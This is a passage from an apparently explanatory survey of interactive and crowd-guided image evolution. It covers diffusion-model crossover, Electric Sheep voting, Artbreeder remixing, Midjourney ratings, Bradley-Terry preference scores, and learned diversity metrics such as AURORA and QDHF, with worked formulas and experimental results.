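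The advantage of human guidance is modest and may not come entirely from breeding. The ten images in the human-guided test were the highest-rated of an entire run. The ten favorites from a few hundred random images might also have beaten ten random ones, but Hall and Yaman did not test this. The significance test covers 310 choices by the same 31 people about the same ten pairs, all from a single run, so it provides little evidence about the results another group of five raters would get.

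The program inserted 17 new random images during the human-guided run. Of these, 14 scored above the average of their generation, and all 17 together averaged 0.67 points above it. If evolution had greatly improved the population, newcomers should have scored worse. Hall and Yaman suggest that raters welcomed novelty. If so, the ratings partly reflected contrast with what raters had just seen, which a fixed scoring model can't capture. The raters also disagreed widely, with the same image receiving both a 1 and a 10, and averaging erased these differences before selection.

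### Breeding with diffusion models

Most recent systems use diffusion models, which learn to turn pure noise into an image by removing the noise in steps, often guided by a text prompt. Artbreeder, a public website for mixing images, started with GANs and now uses diffusion models, according to *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026). Users can steer a diffusion model by changing its noise, internal activity, prompts or weights.

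There is little evidence on how well this works with real users. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a review of the field, notes that human evaluations often consist of one-time judgments of finished images and less often examine how people develop and revise what they want.

Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Diffusion Crossover*, evolve the noise. Their model adds a little fresh noise at each of 1,000 cleaning steps, and they treat the starting noise and all these additions as an image's genes. The user picks two of ten images, and the program blends their noise in different proportions to make ten children. A plain average would not work well, because averaging two independent noise vectors halves their variance, and the model expects full-strength noise. They use a formula that moves along the arc between the two vectors:

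$$z^{(\lambda)} = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z^{(A)} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, z^{(B)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the parents' vectors, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the child lies toward parent B. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an equal blend gives each parent a weight of about 0.71, which preserves the variance. This avoids the kind of drift that affected Deep Interactive Evolution. In the later denoising steps, the program stops blending and uses fresh random noise, which acts as mutation. The longer the blending lasts, the more the children resemble their parents and one another.

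Kumada and colleagues started with varied sofas and reached consistently L-shaped ones by the seventh generation, with each generation taking 40 to 50 seconds. Offspring reliably inherited the overall shape, while details such as cushions varied. The researchers acted as the users themselves, so the result shows that the method can work but not how well it would suit other people. *Evolutionary Retrofitting* (2024) describes a more local kind of crossover, in which the user clicks on points in different images and the program assembles a new latent from the regions around them.

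The best-documented recent system steers the model's internal activity, and it uses Bayesian optimization instead of evolution. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, address the point at which someone has an image in mind and rewriting the prompt no longer brings the result closer. In each of 50 rounds, the user sees four images and picks those nearest to the target. The program uses these choices to estimate the user's satisfaction with images it has not yet shown. If $f_j$ is the estimated satisfaction with image $j$, the probability that the user picks image $w$ from the four is

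$$P(w) = \frac{e^{f_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{f_j}}$$

The next four images mix likely improvements with variations on the current best. Thirty outside volunteers then judged which methods had come closest to the target. The system had a win rate of 70.8%, compared with 15.6% for an existing method that also relied on human choices. A version that replaced the person with a formula measuring similarity to the target reached 31.8%. This is better evidence for human selection than most studies provide, because the automatic version had direct access to the target and still did worse. Showing ten images per round gave worse results than showing four, which Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute to less reliable choices.

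Prompts can also be evolved, as in *SCAPE*, a tool for architects (Lim, Bentley and Ishikawa, 2024). Its genes are six short descriptions of features such as materials, lighting and site. The user picks two parents from any generation and can rate each description as good or bad. The language model GPT-4 then combines and mutates the descriptions, and the image model DALL·E 3 draws the results. According to scores from another AI model, the first generation was 67% more varied than four images that DALL·E 3 made from the same prompt. Users had not yet selected anything, so this gain reflects GPT-4's varied descriptions, not human choice. The last generation differed from the first by 24% more than the first generation's images had differed from one another.

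Of 152 architects invited to connect, 23 tried the tool, and few went beyond three rounds. One architect rated "tropical modernism" as bad because they disliked that particular version, and the program switched to other styles. *PromptEvolver* (2026) runs a similar process without a human selector, using a vision-language model to evolve prompts toward a target image.

The closest documented case to interactive evolution in model weights is *ImageGem* (2025), which uses LoRAs, small sets of weight changes that adapt an image model to a style or subject. From many user-made LoRAs, it learns which directions of change match a person's preferences and moves a model along them. This personalizes the model in one step, whereas interactive evolution uses repeated rounds of selection.

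### What the generator cannot draw

When users evolve noise or prompts, their selections change only the generator's input. If $G$ is the generator and $Z$ the set of inputs the search can try, users can see only images in $\{G(z) : z \in Z\}$. Training fixed that set before the first selection, so users cannot evolve a boot with a generator that can draw only chairs. In Picbreeder, by contrast, the networks gain nodes and connections as they evolve, so the range of possible pictures grows during the search.

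The obvious remedy is a larger generator. A model trained on a large, varied collection of captioned images can draw far more than shoes, and often more than casual use suggests. Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* that a large diffusion model tends to repeat nearly the same composition when given the same prompt with different random noise. They applied quality diversity search to the noise and to the numerical encoding of the prompt, and found much more varied images that still matched the prompt. Their method beat all 12 alternatives on a standard measure that compares generated images with a reference set. The search involved no human selection, but the result shows that part of the model's apparent limit comes from how people usually sample it.

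Evolving prompts extends the reach in a similar way, since a mutation can introduce a subject the user never mentioned. Lim and colleagues argue that image generators return the most probable result for a prompt, and that evolution supplies the missing variety. But the amount of variety depends on where the new words come from. *Steering Large Text-to-Image Model for Abstract Art Synthesis* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lets users evolve prompts for a model adapted to Kandinsky's paintings of the 1920s and early 1930s. The prompts draw on a fixed list of seven attributes with 22 values, so users can explore combinations of those values but can't leave the style. SCAPE has no fixed list, but its ideas come from GPT-4, and Lim and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to give the same "random" color unless told which colors to avoid.

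With a wider range, it is also less clear what counts as a failure. Janmohamed and colleagues found that their search kept images that were very novel but wrong, such as a live turkey for a prompt that asked for a roast one. They discarded such images by requiring a minimum score for matching the prompt. That makes sense for someone who wants images of what they asked for. In an open-ended search, though, the live turkey may be the more interesting find, as Stanley's car was when he was breeding images of aliens.

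The reply therefore pushes the limit back but doesn't remove it. Under the definition that Hughes and colleagues propose, a search within an unchanging generator would stop being open-ended for an observer who had learned everything the generator tends to produce. That could happen in an afternoon with a small generator of shoes, but with a large text-to-image model it might take longer than anyone would spend looking, so in practice people may stop before they reach the limit.

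Limited human attention also leads designers to search only part of what a large model can generate. Rajagopalan and colleagues judged the model's latent space, with about 16,000 dimensions, too large to search with 50 human answers. Choosing any subset of four images conveys at most four bits, so 50 rounds convey at most 200. The team limited the search to geometric distortions of the model's internal features, such as shifting, scaling and bending, and acknowledges that this restricts which changes a user can make.

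## Crowds as the selector: Electric Sheep, Artbreeder and image rating programs

A single user tires after a few hundred images. A crowd can supply far more judgments, but its members disagree, so the designers of a shared system have to decide how to handle disagreement. Electric Sheep counts votes on one population of animations, while Artbreeder lets users continue from whichever image they like. The image generator Midjourney and the makers of public preference datasets collect ratings and turn them into scores.

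### Electric Sheep: votes on a shared population

Scott Draves, a software artist, launched Electric Sheep in August 1999 as a screensaver that shows short abstract animations, called sheep, and uses the idle computers it runs on to render new ones. Each sheep is a fractal flame, a soft, flowing pattern that Draves's software draws from a string of 120 numbers.

Draves's *The Interpretation of Dreams* describes how the system worked in 2003. The server released a new sheep about every five minutes. It picked some of the number strings at random, with rules to avoid malformed sheep, and bred the rest from the living population by mutation and crossover. Viewers voted for the sheep on their screen with the up arrow and against it with the down arrow. Popular sheep lived longer and were more likely to reproduce, so the votes took the place of a fitness formula.

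The server had disk space for only about thirty living sheep and deleted the old ones. With a birth every five minutes, a sheep would have lived about two and a half hours on average, which left little time to collect votes. A deleted sheep could breed again only if an administrator restored it, for example from the numbers stored in a saved video file. Picbreeder, by contrast, kept its published pictures available as parents.

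At that time Draves wrote that as more people voted, the algorithm would turn randomness into "eye candy" more quickly. But two years later, in *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver*, Draves (2005) analyzed statistics from 11 weeks of operation, when users could also design sheep by hand and add them to the gene pool. He concluded that the system mostly amplified the creativity of these human collaborators, and that it behaved less like a traditional genetic algorithm raising a fitness score.

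The two descriptions differ over where good sheep come from. In a traditional genetic algorithm, selection gradually turns random candidates into good ones. An amplifier starts with a good sheep that a person designed, breeds variations on it, and keeps the popular ones on everybody's screens for longer. Votes in an amplifier mostly affect how far a design spreads.

Draves's conclusion is plausible for a system with a small population, short lifespans and voters who want different things. The Living Image Project, which also asked visitors to vote on one population, made little progress in 14 months. But the conclusion comes from a single system in which hand-designed and bred sheep shared a gene pool, so it is weak evidence about what voting could achieve without the designers.

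Draves also came to dislike much of what the crowd chose. In the Vice interview *Do Cyborgs Dream of Electric Sheep*, he said that voting "appeals to the lowest common denominator" and described a "Las Vegas Effect", in which sheep with bright colors and fast motion collected the most votes. So he went through thousands of sheep himself, picked the few he found beautiful, and had the network render them again at high quality. He sold the edited results as limited editions, which paid for the servers.

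Anyone who installed the Electric Sheep screensaver could vote, and about 1,700 computers helped with rendering in one week of November 2003. Voters received nothing beyond the animations. The server published a ranking of contributors by the number of frames their computers had rendered, which rewarded computing power rather than careful judgment.

### Artbreeder: anyone can continue from any image

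In November 2018 Joel Simon released *Ganbreeder.app*, a website he described as essentially Picbreeder powered by BigGAN, a large GAN. Users could ask for an image's children, mix it with other images and share it by its web address. The site later became Artbreeder, which added StyleGAN, another GAN, and community-made models, including one for anime and one for paintings.

As in Deep Interactive Evolution, breeding GAN images means altering their latent vectors. Mixing two images blends their vectors. If $w$ is the weight on parent B, a simple blend is

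$$z = (1-w)\,z_A + w\,z_B$$

Suppose the first number in the vector is 0.8 for parent A and −0.4 for parent B. With $w = 0.25$, the child's first number is 0.5, so the child is closer to A. Crossover in Deep Interactive Evolution would instead copy either 0.8 or −0.4. Blending gives the user finer control, since changing $w$ gradually turns one image into the other.

Artbreeder's present tools use the diffusion models Stable Diffusion and FLUX. According to *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, the four most popular tools (Collage, Composer, Mixer and Splicer2) work in much the same way. The user supplies one or more parent images and, optionally, a text prompt, and adjusts how strongly each input influences the result. By naming something in the prompt, the user can introduce it even if it appears in none of the parent images.

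The site's daily "remix parties" show how shared ancestry guides people. Since April 2024, Artbreeder has posted a seed image each day and invited users to remix any image in the party, keeping some aspect of it while taking it in a new direction. Clicking an image shows its parents and prompt, so newcomers can copy the method as well as the picture. Images on Artbreeder are in the public domain, so no one needs permission to remix them. Over 13 months the parties produced at least 130,882 images, or about 356 per party. Roughly three in five came from more than one parent, and two in three used a prompt.

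Users also like and comment on each other's images, and likes measure success in a party. Unlike a vote in Electric Sheep, a like has no direct effect on reproduction. An image with no likes stays available, and a single user can continue its line. Likes are a poor guide to which images people build on, since more novel images received more likes but fewer remixes.

### Midjourney's image ratings

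Midjourney sells subscriptions to an image generator and asks its subscribers to rate images. According to an older Midjourney help page, raters were to click the image they liked most in each pair, for almost any reason, including color, concept and apparent effort. The company has used the ratings to improve its algorithms and to choose images for its public gallery. Ratings can influence even users who never rate anything, because people look in the gallery for ideas and prompts.

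Early on, Midjourney rewarded raters with free processing time, but it suspended the reward because of automation and abuse, which it thought might account for as much as 50% of the activity. It asked people to continue out of "altruism and fun". It later restored the reward for the 2,000 most active raters each day and warned that using bots or pressing buttons at random could lead to a ban. Under the current rules, described in Midjourney's *Complete Tasks*, the day's top 2,000 raters earn one hour of fast image generation, which expires after 30 days and requires an active subscription. Raters are thus mostly paying customers, and the prize favors people who rate a great deal.

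Midjourney also uses ratings to train a personal profile. When a prompt leaves something open, such as the lighting or the style, the generator fills it in. By default, the result reflects the combined preferences and biases of the Midjourney community, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Personalization instead adjusts the result to one user's choices. It launched in June 2024, according to Gülen (2024), *"The" Midjourney model personalization guide*.

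A profile initially needed many comparisons. After an update, Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* put the minimum at 40 ratings and said that a profile should be fairly stable by 200, though 2,000 would still improve it. The same update let users keep several profiles and build one from a collection of uploaded images. Midjourney has since replaced the one-on-one comparisons with a list of images to scroll and click through, partly because the comparisons made some users anxious, according to its *Personalization and Web Updates*. Midjourney's current help index, *Using the Website*, says that version 7 profiles also work with version 8.2.

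Each profile of a user's taste has a code, and Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that anyone can add another person's code to a prompt. An example in *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025), from Midjourney's anime service niji・journey, applies two profiles to one prompt.

### From pairwise choices to a score

Midjourney has not published the formula behind its scores, but most open projects rely on the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every artifact has a score $s$, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

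$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_B - s_A}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The formula that Rajagopalan and colleagues use for a choice among four images reduces to this one when only two are shown.

Suppose that 100 raters compare images A and B, and 75 prefer A. The odds are three to one, so the gap between the scores is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If 60 of 100 raters prefer B to C, the gap between B and C is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Only the gaps matter, so C can have a score of 0, which gives B 0.41 and A 1.50. The model can now predict a comparison that nobody has made:

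$$P(A \text{ over } C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0 - 1.50}} \approx 0.82$$

Real choices rarely fit a set of scores exactly. If the raters also compare A with C and only 70 of 100 choose A, no set of scores matches all three results. The standard solution is to find the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which here are about 1.08 for A, 0.22 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who chose the first image | Prediction from the fitted scores |
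|---|---|---|
| A with B | 75% | 70% |
| B with C | 60% | 55% |
| A with C | 70% | 75% |

Careless answers shrink the gaps between scores. If half the answers about A and B came from bots clicking at random, A's share would fall from 75% to 62.5%, and the gap in scores from 1.10 to 0.51. Given enough answers, A would still score higher, but a weak preference could easily be hidden by random variation.

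The formula also fails when a crowd's preferences form a cycle. If a third of the raters rank the images A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, although each rater has a clear favorite.

### Public preference datasets

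The Bradley-Terry model by itself can only score images that people have compared. A preference model can also score images that nobody has compared, because it predicts the score from the image and its prompt. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares the main public datasets for training such models. HPD is the Human Preference Dataset, which its developers use to train the Human Preference Score (HPS).

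| Dataset | Images | Choices | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD, first version | 99,000 | 25,000 | Users |
| ImageReward | 50,000 | 137,000 | Annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic | 638,000 | 584,000 | Users |
| HPD, second version | 458,000 | 798,000 | Annotators |
| HPD, third version | 1.08 million | 1.17 million | Annotators and Midjourney users |

The third version of HPD combines judgments from annotators, who were asked to rate images, with choices people made while using an image generator. These choices come from Midjourney's Discord server, where the generator offered four images for a prompt and the user's pick became the label, so each label reflects one person's preference.

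Annotators followed a stricter procedure. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, and annotators qualified by matching the reference answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from this set. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair in the main dataset on beauty, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the second version.

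Ma and colleagues present this as evidence of better data. It probably is in part, but admitting only raters who agree with a panel of artists will raise agreement even if the images are no easier to judge. The third version also added high-quality photographs, which a separate aesthetic model had helped to select, and some comparisons with them may have been easy. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the raters' taste represents the public's.

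The HPSv3 model uses Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to process an image together with its prompt, and a small network turns the result into a score. Training raises the probability $P$ that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the choices people made, using a penalty of $-\ln P$ for each pair. The penalty is 0.69 when the two images have the same score and 0.29 when the preferred image scores 1.10 higher.

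HPSv3 accounts for uncertainty by predicting a mean and a spread for each image's score, then averaging the probability of winning over the possible scores. A lead of 1.10 gives a 75% chance of winning if both scores are certain, but only about 70% if each has a standard deviation of 1. This lets the model make less confident predictions where labels are unreliable.

Ma and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as annotator uncertainty or error. They trained only on annotated pairs where confidence in the majority choice exceeded 95%, which makes sense for a general quality score. For steering a search, however, a pair that splits the raters evenly may contain two images that some people each like strongly. Leaving such pairs out means the model learns most about the tastes people share.

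The model can then select images without a person. In Ma and colleagues' Chain-of-Human-Preference method, several generators each make multiple images from the same prompt, and the program picks the generator with the highest average score. That generator produces more batches, and HPSv3 picks the best image in each round. Any such loop calls for caution, because a search that pushes hard on a learned score can exploit its mistakes. In Hall and Yaman's automatic runs, scores rose while viewers saw no improvement. Developers also train generators directly on preference scores, which can reduce the variety of their output.

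### One person's choice and the average

Suppose that 100 people compare a strange image with a pleasant one, and 30 of them prefer the strange one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the pleasant image a lead of 0.85. That lead still implies that about 30% of people would choose the strange image, but a program that keeps only the higher-scoring image will keep the pleasant one every time and ignore the minority's preference.

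Electric Sheep is less severe, because votes only change an animation's odds of reproducing. The strange animation may have offspring before the server deletes it. But it competes for space with more popular ones, and everyone's votes affect what everyone sees, so the 70 people who dislike it can get it deleted sooner.

On Artbreeder those 70 people can ignore the image. If each of its 30 admirers has a 5% chance of remixing it, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. A single remix continues the line, regardless of what the majority thinks.

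Branching also has drawbacks. People have to notice an image before they can continue from it, so a gallery sorted by popularity can bring back some of the majority's influence. Branching also spreads the crowd's effort over many lines, some of which interest very few people. And a remix gives little information about any other image, whereas a preference model trained on a million choices can score images that no one has time to look at.

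Personalization lies between the two approaches. It gives each user a separate profile, so a person with unusual taste no longer needs most other users to agree. But the profile still pools that person's past choices. When Stanley's alien began to look like a car, a profile trained on his earlier choices would probably have favored another alien.

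## Diversity metrics learned from human feedback

Votes and preference scores record which artifacts people like. A quality diversity search also needs a diversity metric because it determines which artifacts compete for a place in the archive. The metric measures how much two artifacts differ and in what respect.

No measure of difference is neutral. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values, yet viewers see the same photograph. Someone has to decide which differences count or choose a procedure for deciding.

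### What a hand-made metric leaves out

In most systems the designer writes the diversity metric. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that learns to push an air-hockey puck. If the metric records only where the puck stops, the program searches for many stopping points. The metric doesn't distinguish a direct route from one that bounces off a wall to the same point, so the program need not keep both.

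The choice of metric also determines what the collection is good for. In *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022), Grillotti and Cully describe two metrics used with the same six-legged robot. Measuring how long each leg touches the ground yields many fast ways to walk, which helps the robot recover from a damaged leg. Measuring where the robot stands after three seconds yields walks in many directions, which helps it navigate. A designer who doesn't yet know what the collection is for has little basis for choosing between the two metrics.

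### Learning the metric without people

Grillotti and Cully's AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities) derives the metric from the robot's own sensor data:

1. The robot tries out a candidate, and the program records raw data, such as a color picture taken from above. At 64 by 64 pixels, the picture consists of 12,288 numbers.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to squeeze data into a few numbers and then rebuild the original from them, reduces the record to a short description, usually of ten numbers.
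3. The program adds the candidate to the archive if its description is far enough from those already there. A candidate that is too close to an existing one can still replace it by being better.
4. At growing intervals, the program retrains the autoencoder on everything in the archive and recomputes all the descriptions.

Retraining changes the scale of the descriptions, so no fixed threshold for "far enough" would work. AURORA adjusts the threshold $d_{\min}$ to keep the archive near a target size $N$:

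$$d_{\min} \leftarrow d_{\min}\big(1 + K(|C| - N)\big)$$

Here $|C|$ is the current size of the archive and $K$ is a small constant. When the archive grows too large, the threshold rises and fewer new candidates qualify.

In three simulated tasks, AURORA covered the robots' possible final positions about as well as a similar search that used those positions as its metric. It also found variety that the hand-made metric did not measure. In some runs, the six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back, and the air-hockey arm found more routes to the same stopping points. In air hockey, this variety came with lower average quality.

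An autoencoder learns whatever helps it rebuild the data, which may have little to do with what anyone cares about. Grillotti and Cully's 2022 paper points out that AURORA tries to cover everything a robot can do, so irrelevant behaviors take up places in an archive of limited size. Their remedy stretches distances near behaviors that have recently proved useful for a task. The distance from a new candidate $x$ to an archived behavior $y$ becomes

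$$d'(x,y) = r(x)\,\lVert b_x - b_y\rVert, \qquad r(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert u_i - b_x\rVert\right)^{-1}$$

where $b_x$ and $b_y$ are the descriptions and $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are the useful behaviors nearest to $x$. If $x$ lies 0.5 from them on average, its distances double, and it enters the archive more easily. If it lies 2 away, its distances halve. This requires a program that can tell which behaviors were useful, and Ding and colleagues argue that such extra machinery makes the approach harder to apply in open-ended settings.

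Tests by other researchers give conflicting results on how well AURORA performs. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that AURORA performs only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with a hand-made metric. But in *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) found that on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, AURORA's QD score was about 3% of the score for the hand-made metric. On a two-legged robot, AURORA beat the hand-made metric by about two thirds. These comparisons used only three runs per task, but the gap on Ant is too large to be noise.

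### The question and the triplet loss

Ding and colleagues' Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF) also compresses artifacts into short descriptions, but uses human similarity judgments to determine what the descriptions preserve.

A feature extractor first turns each artifact into a list of numbers. For images this is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which gives 512 numbers. A projection then reduces the list to two numbers, which fix the artifact's place on the MAP-Elites grid. If $f(x)$ is the list of features of artifact $x$, its position is

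$$z = W f(x)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights with two rows and, for images, 512 columns. The feature extractor stays fixed, and only $W$ changes during training.

To train $W$, a rater looks at three artifacts and answers one question: is the second or the third more similar to the first? Suppose the answer is the second. The projection should then place the second artifact closer to the first than the third is, and the triplet loss measures how far it falls short:

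$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

$D$ is the distance between two positions, and $m$ is the margin by which the third artifact should be farther from the first than the second is. Take $z_1=(0,0)$, $z_2=(1,0)$, $z_3=(0.8,0)$ and $m=0.2$. The distances from the first artifact are 1 and 0.8, so the loss is $0.2 + 1 - 0.8 = 0.4$. If the third artifact were at $(1.1, 0)$, the order would be right but the margin too small, and the loss would be 0.1. Once the third artifact is at least 1.2 from the first, the loss is zero and this answer no longer affects training.

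Training can't move the three artifacts independently, because the same weights determine every artifact's position. Suppose the horizontal position in the example is the sum of two features, brightness and size. The second artifact is the same size as the first but brighter by 1, and the third is as bright as the first but larger by 0.8. Halving the weight on brightness moves the second artifact to $(0.5, 0)$ and brings the loss to zero. It also halves the effect of brightness everywhere on the grid, so more artifacts that differ only in brightness will share a cell, and the program will keep only the best of them.

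### Four rounds of fitting

The first judgments compare random artifacts, most of them poor, so they may miss the differences that matter among good ones. QDHF therefore fits the projection four times, at the first iteration and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search. Each time, it uses a quarter of its judgment budget on artifacts that include the latest ones found, then restarts MAP-Elites with the current artifacts in their new positions. In a search of 1,000 iterations, the last fit is at iteration 500, and the metric stays fixed after that.

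Ding and colleagues also tested a simpler version that collects all the judgments at the start. Comparing the two versions shows how much the refitting contributes.

### Robots and simulated raters

The first tests used two tasks where the researchers already knew the metric the program should learn. The metric was the position of the arm's tip for a simulated robot arm with ten joints, and the robot's final position for a robot in a maze. A formula answered the similarity questions in place of people by comparing these true positions. It gave 1,000 answers for the arm and 200 for the maze.

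Ding and colleagues scored each method in two ways, both on a grid built from the true metric. The score for all solutions counts everything the search produced, while the score for the final archive counts only what the method still held at the end. The table gives QD scores from 0 to 100, and for AURORA each column shows the best of four variants.

| Metric that guided the search | Arm, all solutions | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions | Maze, final archive |
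|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AURORA variant | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF, all judgments at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF, four fits | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True metric | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

On the arm, QDHF found nearly everything a search using the true metric would have found, and far more than AURORA. Most of this advantage comes from the refitting. In the maze, QDHF leads AURORA in all solutions by only two points, about as much as the variation Ding and colleagues report for each method.

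QDHF did less well when only the solutions kept in its final archive were counted. Its score fell by about a fifth on the arm and by nearly half in the maze, where it ended slightly below the best AURORA variant. Part of the loss probably comes from the shape of the learned grid. Ding and colleagues note that the learned map of the maze was a rotated version of the real one. The cells of a rotated or stretched grid don't line up with the true cells, so robots that belong in different true cells can compete for one learned cell.

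The final archive matters more for open-ended search than Ding and colleagues' emphasis on all solutions found suggests. The search continues from the archive, so an artifact that was found and then deleted can no longer serve as a stepping stone, and a user browsing the archive will not see it.

The features also made these tests easier than they look. For the arm, the extractor supplied the sine and cosine of each segment's direction. The horizontal position of the tip is

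$$x_{\text{tip}} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} l_i \cos(\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_i)$$

where $l_i$ is the length of segment $i$ and the $\alpha$'s are the joint angles. The vertical position is the same sum with sines. Both are weighted sums of the supplied features, so some choice of $W$ reproduces the true metric exactly. The same holds for the maze, where the features included the robot's position at every moment. AURORA received the same features, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but there is no such guarantee that two weighted sums of CLIP features capture what people see in a picture.

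### Fewer judgments and wrong ones

Ding and colleagues found that collecting more judgments on the arm task gave higher QD scores. The scores closely followed the projection's accuracy on held-out judgments. Developers could therefore use this accuracy to check during a run whether they have collected enough feedback, without knowing the true metric.

They also reversed a random share of the answers to imitate careless raters:

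| Answers reversed | QD score, all solutions | QD score, final archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| 5% | 72.4 | 55.6 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 44.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 | 35.4 |

An error rate of 5% made almost no difference. At 20%, QDHF still beat both AURORA and the version that received all its judgments at the start, even though those judgments contained no errors. The final archive lost 37% of its score, compared with 14% for the search as a whole.

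Random errors are the easiest to tolerate because they partly cancel out over many answers, but a bias that raters share does not. If no rater notices a certain difference, every answer about it errs the same way, and collecting more answers only trains the projection to ignore that difference more reliably.

### Images and a model of human similarity

The image experiments are closer to QDHF's purpose, because no true diversity metric exists for images. The search changed the starting noise of Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to score how well each image matched the prompt. The goal was to fill a 20 by 20 grid with varied images for a single prompt, such as "an image of a bear in a national park".

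The 10,000 similarity judgments here also came from a model, DreamSim, which Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) trained on human answers. They used Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 sets of three images, each set from one simple prompt, and asked online workers which of two images was more like the third. After ten rounds of voting, they dropped any set on which the workers disagreed or that had fewer than six votes. This left 20,019 sets with about seven votes each. They then fine-tuned several existing vision models with a version of the triplet loss. The resulting model agreed with the human choice in 96.16% of held-out sets, while the best existing models without this training agreed about 90% of the time.

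The 96% applies only to comparisons on which everyone agreed. Fu and colleagues chose these because they wanted to capture an instinctive sense of similarity that all viewers share. But about four out of five sets were dropped in the process, so the model learned little about differences that some people notice and others don't. Those differences may matter most in a search meant to serve people with different tastes.

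Ding and colleagues compared QDHF with a baseline that generated 2,000 images from random noise and kept the 400 that best matched the prompt. Across 100 simple prompts, QDHF's images matched the prompt slightly better (68.47 against 67.64). The average DreamSim distance between QDHF's images was 0.517, compared with 0.405 for the baseline's. The difference in distance is weak evidence about human perception, because the feedback also came from DreamSim, and a search that uses DreamSim to spread out its images should score well on that measure.

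A blind user study gives better evidence. Online workers compared a set of QDHF's images with a set of the baseline's for each of the 100 prompts, with 50 evaluations per prompt. They preferred QDHF's set in 58.4% of cases and the baseline's in 31.9%, and could not decide in the rest. They found QDHF's set more diverse in 66.7% of cases and the baseline's in 24.8%. For another 100 prompts that combined two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock", they judged QDHF's images more accurate in 52.8% of cases and the baseline's in 40.6%. Stable Diffusion often gives an object the wrong color for such prompts, and a more varied set is more likely to include a correct image.

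People saw more variety, but Ding and colleagues' study doesn't show that human similarity judgments produced it. The study did not test AURORA or a hand-made metric on images, so quality diversity search with any sensible metric might have done as well. Janmohamed and colleagues' search without human selection suggests this.

The baseline may also have been weak. In Ding and colleagues' examples, the baseline's 16 images are those that best match the prompt, while QDHF's 16 are an even sample from across its grid, which favors QDHF on variety. They also describe drawing the baseline's starting noise uniformly between 0 and 1, although Stable Diffusion usually starts from normally distributed noise. If the description is accurate, the baseline may have been less varied than the model is in ordinary use.

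Two prompts were exceptions to the general result. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most users found QDHF's images more diverse, but more than half preferred the baseline's, and some said they wanted images focused on the content. For "an image of urban downtown", QDHF produced day and night scenes that otherwise looked much alike. Ding and colleagues suspect that DreamSim doesn't handle cityscapes well. This would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that DreamSim relies much more on foreground objects than on the background, since a city view may not have a clear foreground object.

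### What two dimensions can hide

For the bear prompt, the bear's size varied visibly along one axis of QDHF's grid, and the landscape changed along both, from rocky to green and from land to water. A sleeping bear and a fishing bear of the same size in similar landscapes would probably share a cell, and the program would keep only the one that matched the prompt better.

More dimensions would separate them, but the number of grid cells grows very quickly. With 20 intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 400 cells, three give 8,000, and ten give about ten trillion. AURORA can work with ten because it uses a distance threshold instead of a grid. When Grillotti and Cully tested it with only two, the six-legged robot ended up in fewer different orientations than with more dimensions. Its range of final positions hardly shrank, so checking positions alone would have missed the loss.

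In the maze, the two-number version also gave very different descriptions to some robots that had stopped close together. When Grillotti and Cully retrained the autoencoder from scratch on the finished archive, the map became more coherent. This suggests that repeated small updates during an uneven search can leave a tangled metric. QDHF also updates its projection in steps, but its weighted sums can't fold the map over itself as an autoencoder can.

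### Asking for more in each answer

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) published the same basic idea in *Diversity from Human Feedback* eight days before Ding and colleagues. They argue that even experts may be unable to define a good metric for a complicated strategy game such as StarCraft, although a player can easily say which opponents play alike. Their method, DivHF, shows a rater three artifacts and asks which two are most similar and which two are most different. The answer ranks all three pairs. Because there are six possible rankings, it gives up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for QDHF's question.

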